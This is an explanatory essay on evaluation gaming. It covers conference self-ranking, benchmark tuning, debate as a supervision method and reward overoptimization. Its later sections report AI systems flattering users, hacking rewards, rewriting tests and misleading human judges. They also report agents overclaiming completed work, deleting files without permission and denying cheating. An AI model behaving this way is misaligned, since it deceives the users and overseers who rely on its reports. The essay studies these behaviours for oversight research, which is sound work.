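ICML already asks competitors to rank their own entries. The statistician Weijie Su proposed this in 2021 for conferences where many authors submit several papers at once. In Su's "isotonic mechanism", authors list their papers from best to worst, and software changes the review scores as little as possible to fit that order. It chooses the new scores r that minimize

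(r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)² + … + (rₙ − yₙ)²

where the y's are the original scores and the r's must follow the author's order. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give the example of four papers with scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, whose author thinks the third is better than the second. The software averages those two scores, so the papers end up with 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. You-Rank-We-Rank would have given both of the middle papers a 4.

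Averaging makes sense in peer review because it uses the information in both scores, but it would remove only half the gain from clones. In the example with clones A and B, both would get 1,500 when the scores contradicted the developer's ranking, and one would keep its 1,510 when they agreed with it. The developer's best score would therefore average 1,505.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested the mechanism on 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 papers. For each paper, they picked one review score at random and used the average of the others as a stand-in for the correct score. The mechanism reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. This shows that authors' rankings can help predict other reviewers' scores, which are not quite the same as a measure of quality.

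The citation figures also provide some evidence about quality. Su and Su report that the papers that authors ranked highest averaged twice as many citations over 16 months as the ones they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked highest by their authors. Some of the difference may arise because authors promote their favorite papers harder.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that authors have no incentive to rank their papers dishonestly, even when the rankings matter, if their benefit is an additive convex function of the scores. "Additive" means that the benefits of separate papers add up, and "convex" means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Such an author would be at least as happy with an 8 and a 4 as with two 6s. A false ranking tends to pull scores together, so it doesn't help.

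An author who wants as many acceptances as possible can gain by ranking papers dishonestly. Suppose the cutoff is 6 and the author expects two papers to score 8 and 5. If the author ranks them honestly, the conference accepts only the first. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, the mechanism gives both a 6.5, and both get in. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the same lie would give both papers a 5, and the conference would reject both. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem and several others that colleagues had raised, such as professors who favor the papers of students about to graduate.

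The 2023 rankings had no effect on decisions, and only 59.4% of the authors said they would probably give the same ranking if rankings did.

Authors have much less to gain from lying under ICML's 2026 policy. They rank their papers right after the submission deadline, before they see any scores. Area chairs then learn which papers' scores change a lot when corrected using the author's ranking, but not whether the correction raised or lowered them. They can recruit another reviewer or reread the reviews. A dishonest author can therefore gain little more than a closer look at a paper, which might not go in the author's favor.

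The policy has a weakness in handling co-authors. ICML runs the mechanism for each author separately and averages the results, because this method reduced error the most in the 2023 data. But Su and colleagues had noted that it doesn't generally guarantee honesty, whereas the two methods they compared it with do under certain conditions.

Authors with a single paper, about 76% of ICML's authors in 2023, can't take part. A smaller share of papers is left out, since 77% had at least one author with several submissions. Authors with long lists benefit most, because a long ranking contains more information. Su and colleagues found that splitting long lists by topic could spread the benefit more evenly while still reducing the squared error by about 21%.

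Weijie Su and his colleagues were running a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 and expected to report the results later that year. Su was also the conference's integrity chair, so an independent evaluation would be good as well.

### Tuning every model before the test

Many AI benchmarks use fixed questions instead of votes. A developer can raise its score by training a model on similar questions, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this as a game in which each developer receives

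benefit = reward for its rank − cost of extra tuning

They show that the game can settle into an equilibrium only if nobody does any extra tuning. Tuning costs the last-place developer money without improving its rank, so it stops. The developer just above then no longer needs tuning to stay ahead, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies up to the top. But once everyone has stopped, a developer just behind a rival may be able to overtake it cheaply. If the reward for moving up exceeds the cost anywhere in the ranking, somebody starts tuning again and no equilibrium exists.

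Chen and colleagues propose a method called tune-before-test, in which organizers train every model on the same examples before testing it. The first examples help a model most, so this training gives every model the easy improvements. If developers know that further tuning will gain them little, they have less reason to do it.

The researchers illustrated this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Winogrande, a test that asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. Without shared tuning, one developer could have changed the models' ranking with 18 extra training steps of eight examples each. After 3,000 steps of shared tuning, the developer would have needed 384,668 extra steps.

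That last number is only a rough indication, because it comes from extending curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the researchers ran. The example is also favorable, because the largest model is 28 times the size of the smallest. The leading companies' best models are much closer in ability, which would make it easier for one to overtake another.

Shared tuning takes computing time and requires suitable training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses only one example from the benchmark, then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This version made the rankings on two mathematics tests more consistent with each other. Organizers still need to be able to train each model, which companies with closed models may refuse to allow.

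On Arena, training every model on the same votes might even out differences in length and charm, but visitors would then be judging models that nobody could use. Readers made the same complaint about Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick.

Organizers could instead reduce the reward for a narrow lead. They can decide whether to announce a first place, even though they can't control how customers and journalists react to it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes correcting each model's score for how much luck its rank suggests and grouping models into tiers.

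Tiers give developers less reason to compete for places within a tier, but more reason to compete for places near the boundary between tiers. Chen and colleagues make the same point about prizes for the top few places, which concentrate competition around the cutoff.

### A contest with one final entry per team

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that combines several of these ideas. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest. The organizers chose recent texts that the systems were unlikely to have seen in training. Teams could submit several versions, but each had to name one as its primary submission within a week of the deadline. Only that version could go on to professional annotators, who marked the errors in its translations.

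Each team had to choose its primary entry before seeing the human scores, so it couldn't wait and keep its luckiest version. You-Rank-We-Rank also works because competitors have to choose before they know which entry will do best. In 2025, 36 teams sent in 96 submissions. The organizers added 24 other systems, mostly well-known language models, to compare with the teams' primary entries.

The organizers couldn't afford to have professional annotators judge every system, so they used automatic metrics, programs that estimate the quality of a translation, to decide which systems the annotators would see. Teams therefore still have a reason to tune their systems to score well on the metrics.

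One way to do that is re-ranking, a form of best-of-N selection in which a system writes many candidate translations and uses a metric to choose one. Eleven teams reported using one common form of re-ranking. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic scores might favor such systems.

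Automatic metrics ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but the human annotators placed it considerably below the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best in the category for smaller, openly available models. The organizers list training on preferences among its methods but not re-ranking, so re-ranking may not explain the gap. The system could instead have learned during training to produce translations that score well on the metrics.

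An earlier study, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), tested re-ranking directly. In several cases where a single metric chose the translations, people rated them significantly worse than the system's ordinary output, while other automatic metrics rated them significantly better. Checking one metric against another would therefore have missed the problem, probably because the metrics share some weaknesses. When a combination of metrics chose the translations, people preferred them to the ordinary output.

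### Can a voting rule be completely safe?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. This is true of every voting rule that can elect any of three or more options, lets voters rank the options in any order, involves no chance, and doesn't let a single voter always decide the result.

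This means that no formula for choosing a winner will make strategic voting pointless in every case. Harmonic weighting, for example, can make some manipulation less effective but can't rule it out. The guarantee for You-Rank-We-Rank is consistent with this, because it limits what developers can gain from their entries and doesn't cover dishonest voters.

Organizers can sometimes avoid the theorem's conclusion by using a rule that doesn't meet its assumptions. For example, they could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. No voter could gain by lying, but one eccentric ballot might decide the contest.

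Another option is to score each entry by the median of the judges' numbers. If three reviewers give a paper 5, 6 and 8, the median is 6. The reviewer who gave the 5 can't lower the median by switching to a 1, although the average would fall from 6.3 to 5. This protects the result from reviewers who exaggerate their real opinions. It works less well against a rival who thinks the paper deserves an 8 but gives it a 1, which lowers the median to 5.

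The theorem also doesn't establish how often lying benefits the liar or how much effort it takes. For benchmarks made up of several tests, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test as a voter and examines whether a developer with a limited budget could reach first place by training for some of them. An organizer can't make this impossible, but may be able to make it too expensive to be worthwhile.

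### Who enforces the rules?

A rule also needs an organizer willing to enforce it, and Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Arena's announcement that its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. Arena also announced that it raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

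Arena argued in its October announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, but stricter rules would hurt some of its possible customers. A cap on private variants, or a requirement to publish the scores of withdrawn ones, would mainly affect the developers that test the most. There is no evidence that payments have changed a ranking, and Arena has a commercial reason to protect its reputation, because its leaderboard is worth little if nobody trusts it. But outsiders can't fully check whether payments affect rankings, because Arena promises to share only some of its data.

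WMT's organizers have potential conflicts of interest too. Tom Kocmi, first author of the 2025 findings, worked at Cohere. Cohere's Command A competed and was also one of the automatic judges, as was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But human annotators determined the final ranking, and the organizers published all the submissions and human judgments, so anyone can check them for favoritism.

The table compares these rules with the main ones from earlier sections.

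| Rule | What it stops | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| You-Rank-We-Rank | Nearly all the gain from entering clones together | One unlucky model can pull down a developer's others; clones can still enter one at a time |
| Authors rank their own papers | Some of the harm from noisy reviews | No help for authors with one paper; lying can pay if the scores decide acceptance |
| Tuning every model before the test | Small advantages from training for a benchmark | Computing time; organizers must be able to train every model |
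| One primary entry per team | Choosing the luckiest version after the judges have scored it | Readers don't learn how the other versions would have done |
| Human judges after automatic scoring | Winning by pleasing the metrics alone | Expensive; metrics may still decide who reaches the judges |
| Tiers instead of exact ranks | Fights over leads that may be luck | More competition at the boundaries between tiers |
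| Publishing every private variant's score | Hidden best-of-N selection | Developers may experiment less, or test elsewhere |
| Style control | Gains from length and formatting | Can remove credit for useful detail |
| Harmonic weighting | Some of the gain from adding other models | Reorders some models even when nobody is cheating |
| Partition method | Marking down rivals to help one's own entry | Some good entries lose their places; fewer specialists can review each paper |
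| Randomized assignment | Reliably getting a chosen reviewer | Slightly poorer matches between reviewers and papers |

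## Do better judges and better questioning resist persuasion?

None of these rules makes a judge better at telling a good answer from an appealing one. In the effort model from the first section, organizers could also lower the weight on appeal by choosing judges who are harder to impress or by helping the judges they have.

### Do experts judge differently?

Experts and ordinary readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes an experiment in which 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by people with passages by AI models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers favored the human writing on quality by nearly eight to one. The general readers chose the AI passage in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The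 trained readers also agreed with one another far more, scoring 0.41 to the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time until the researchers trained the models further on particular authors' books. Experts and general readers then both preferred the AI's writing, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 39 percentage points to 7. The extra training may have removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to spot AI. The new passages may simply have been better, so we can't say that the experts were fooled, but a competitor who knows what experts dislike can train a model to avoid it.

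Expertise also seems quite narrow. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers judging answers slightly outside their specialty deferred to a model's answer significantly more often than those judging within it. General education may matter too. An exploratory study in urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), offered people one chatbot that prescribed medicine and another that declined to. More educated participants chose the one that declined 64% of the time, compared with 28% for less educated participants. Some felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value.

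Superficial appeal can still sway experts, as it did when the conference reviewers gave padded reviews higher ratings. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so a site that needs millions of votes can't rely on them.

### Practice, feedback and fact-checking tools

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much different aids help ordinary judges. People recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

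The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work on those hard sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but people did significantly worse than unaided judges when it was wrong. Overall, showing the verdict did not improve accuracy further.

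In a later round, unaided people were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. They had more practice by then, and weaker judges may also have dropped out. The quotations no longer helped with the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate, so an aid that helps beginners can hinder experienced judges.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both researchers from the Turing-test experiments described earlier, studied AI advisers that, unlike the fact-checker, were instructed to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without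 that feedback, the wrong adviser was about as persuasive as the right one (48% and 38%).

Being right gave the adviser little advantage. In the first experiment, people accepted its answer to the last question 76% of the time when the answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who noticed that an adviser was unreliable still couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deceiving them.

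Most judges get no such feedback. Arena, for example, doesn't tell its voters which answer was correct. Feedback may also change only what people infer from their tastes, without changing the tastes themselves. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the human-written text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, whether or not they had received feedback. Readers without feedback relied more on the mistaken assumption that the more readable text was the human one.

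There is less evidence that extra time helps. Turing-test judges gained little, if anything, when their interviews went from five minutes to fifteen.

### AI-written critiques

Organizers can also give judges a list of possible flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critiques sometimes included invented problems. Jain and colleagues report that in the research on code, a model called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

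Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If that pattern is general, an AI critic is less likely to catch an author who leaves out an awkward detail than one who gets something wrong. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well.

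AAAI's 2026 conference gave every paper an AI-written review and surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses, in which participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is evidence that researchers liked the AI reviews, but not that the conference made better decisions.

When every judge reads the same critique, their verdicts can also become less independent. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but the risk is real, because a mistake in a shared critique can mislead every judge who reads it.

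### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a protocol in which two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model earns a reward if the judge picks its answer, so each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, and the judge doesn't have to find them.

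The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a character in a novel ever left home. The debater who falsely says the character never left has to defend that claim against the whole book, while the opponent only has to quote one sentence that places the character somewhere else.

To expose a lie in a debate, the opponent has to find the flaw and explain it briefly, and the judge has to recognize it. If each of these three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the opponent exposes 73% of lies. If an exposed lie always loses and an unexposed one always wins, lying wins 27% of debates. But if each step succeeds only 75% of the time, the opponent exposes 42% of lies and lying wins 58% of debates, which reverses the incentive to be honest.

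### Debate with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first successful test of debate on a realistic task. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text.

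The researchers compared debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with the single adviser. Debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage disappeared: judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% with the single adviser. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at lying.

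*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

Khan and colleagues also made the AI debaters more persuasive, partly by having another model choose the most convincing of up to 16 arguments (best-of-N selection). As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Judges who heard from a single adviser instead became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. This is the most encouraging result for debate, but the judges in this part of the study were AI models. The closest evidence on human judges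 is Michael and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with skilled people. Its results follow the same pattern, but the differences could be due to chance.

Two newer experiments did not use a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half skeptics, to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy stayed at about 60% with a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics it was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

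Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known facts about science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, which could account for just over half of the gain.

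| Experiment | Task and debaters | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, AI debaters | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims, AI debaters | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technology, AI debaters | 49% | 58% |

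Apart from the GPT-4 experiment, the advantage is about ten points each time, which is impressive for such different tasks. But part of the advantage comes from the comparison with a single adviser that argued for a wrong answer half the time, which makes it worse than most real assistants. Michael and colleagues chose this adviser as a worst case.

Some experiments found no benefit. Carro and colleagues cite two from 2022, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the same kind of reading question. Jain and colleagues gave some fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments about each sentence. This kept them from relying too much on the AI, but they were no more accurate than with no help, and they may have ignored both arguments.

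Combining judges' votes may help more than letting the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, and discussion among the judges didn't raise it further.

### Can a debater win without being right?

A dishonest debater might win by making the issue too complicated to settle. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The argument has a 63% chance of containing a mistake, but any particular step an opponent challenges is almost certainly correct. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In one proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true and doesn't have to name the faulty one. The evidence for it is mainly mathematical and depends on assumptions about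 the arguments.

Judges may also reward style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using AI debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments with extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an emphasis on first impressions. Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Between evenly matched debaters, that equals about 60 points on Arena's scale. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect.

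The judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is hardly better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each of the four mysteries always had the same order, so two of them may just have been harder.

Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to only one side. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might cancel out, although the judge would then have fewer useful arguments to consider. Style seems to have mattered less in the reading experiments. Michael and colleagues blamed it for only 8% of the mistakes in human debates. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Organizers could prevent some of these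 errors by requiring a second round, and they could ask judges to concentrate on evidence. In the detective study, judges who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may have been better judges anyway.

The hardest question is whether the results carry over to AI models more skilled than their judges. In the reading task, the debaters had an advantage because they could read the story, and one genuine quotation could settle a dispute about it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. A more capable AI might instead have an advantage in reasoning, where there may be nothing to quote.

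The COVID-19 and technology experiments partly resolve this, since debate helped people even though no story was hidden from them. But the questions were still about facts, and the debaters could supply information the judges lacked. People in these experiments did not judge long proofs or large computer programs.

### Debate with AI judges

AI developers increasingly use one model to judge another, which is far cheaper than paying people. The evidence that debate helps is less consistent for these judges than for human ones. On the hidden stories, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges more than it helped people. The AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with a single adviser. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the judges often already knew the facts, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model,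 from 72% to 48%.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. Their judges could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle, and a proposed solution. One model defended the solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and human judges might benefit more from hearing a reply.

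The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debaters that had. One model played both the solver of a mathematics problem and the critic, and a weaker model judged. When the solver trained without a critic, its scores kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy with a critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with an answer key.

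This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

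## How far does the comparison with AI models gaming their overseers hold?

Training made the critic in that experiment write longer critiques because longer ones won more often, although nobody had told it to. Many AI safety researchers worry about the same process on a larger scale, where a model trained on an overseer's judgments might learn to win approval without doing what the overseer wants. An overseer is any person or system whose judgments developers use to train or check a model.

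### How developers train a model on human ratings

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments shape the model in three steps.

1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, usually by means of the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses.
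3. The language model trains on the scores. It answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

Developers use a reward model because asking a person about every answer would be too slow and expensive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse in this procedure: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with a few minutes to check it thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Developers care about correctness, but the training responds only to the reward model's score.

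The three routes to a better verdict described in the first section all have counterparts in AI models. A model can make its answers more pleasing, for instance by flattering the user. It can choose what the judge sees by reporting only the parts of a job that went well. It can also influence the judging, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check its code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

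### Too much optimization can make answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as those answers score higher on a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and counted its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preference labels, optimized answers against the small models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the large one.

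True quality rose at first and later fell. Two formulas described the curves:

best-of-N selection: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how much the optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the small model's mistakes reduce that gain. With N attempts, d² is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

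To see the shape of the curve for best-of-N selection, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Attempts | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the small model's scores would notice nothing wrong, because those scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, gave better results.

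This is worse than the luck that inflates Arena scores. A lucky variant on Arena loses only part of its lead, so choosing it does no harm. Gao and colleagues showed that if a reward model's errors were ordinary noise, part of any gain in score would likewise be real, and true quality would always rise with the score. Quality fell, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. The heavy optimization probably also found unusual answers that the small model badly overrated.

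Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges true quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that there is still no equally clear formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. In both experiments a model supplied the "true" quality, so neither shows how people would have judged the answers.

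### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues did use human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge work the models produced before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 readers who judged the answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

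| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the answers were correct barely more often than before. The reading model defended its wrong answers more consistently, using invented or cherry-picked evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried.

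Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages at all. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, although their paper hadn't mentioned it.

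The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the model can usually see the material it has to answer questions about. It is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the judge has what it needs to find the truth. Newer evidence suggests the danger extends beyond such cases. In the debate-training study described in the previous section, a model that trained on mathematics problems against a weaker judge also earned rising scores while its answers got worse.

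### The flattering GPT-4o update

The clearest example from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the effort model from the first section, the update increased the weight on appeal. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much of the change came from the ratings.

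When ChatGPT's users rate a response, they are often judging an opinion about themselves, their plans or their work. Scientists who rated reviews of their own papers were also judging opinions about their work, and they gave the favorable reviews much higher marks. ChatGPT's users also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

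Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of user judgment that had helped cause it. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

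### Reports that leave things out

AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as editing files, increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The user often reads only the agent's final report, so an agent can get a good verdict by reporting selectively, like a company that publishes only its best demonstration.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of what they had done. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Reports were therefore misleading in about 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

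In ordinary use the worst cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests. The two figures measure different things, because Tosato chose tasks in which skipping work is tempting and counted every undisclosed gap, while Zhang counted only severe cases across all sorts of work.

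In October, Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index based on 90,000 real agent sessions with 27 models. Arena reports that newer generations behave better, but that even the leading models still sometimes delete files without permission or falsely claim to have made checks.

Dividing the work helps only partly. Tosato found that requiring agents to delegate to other agents made their reviews more complete, but that a large majority of the reviews that still had gaps were misleading.

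Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Do models learn what the grader rewards?

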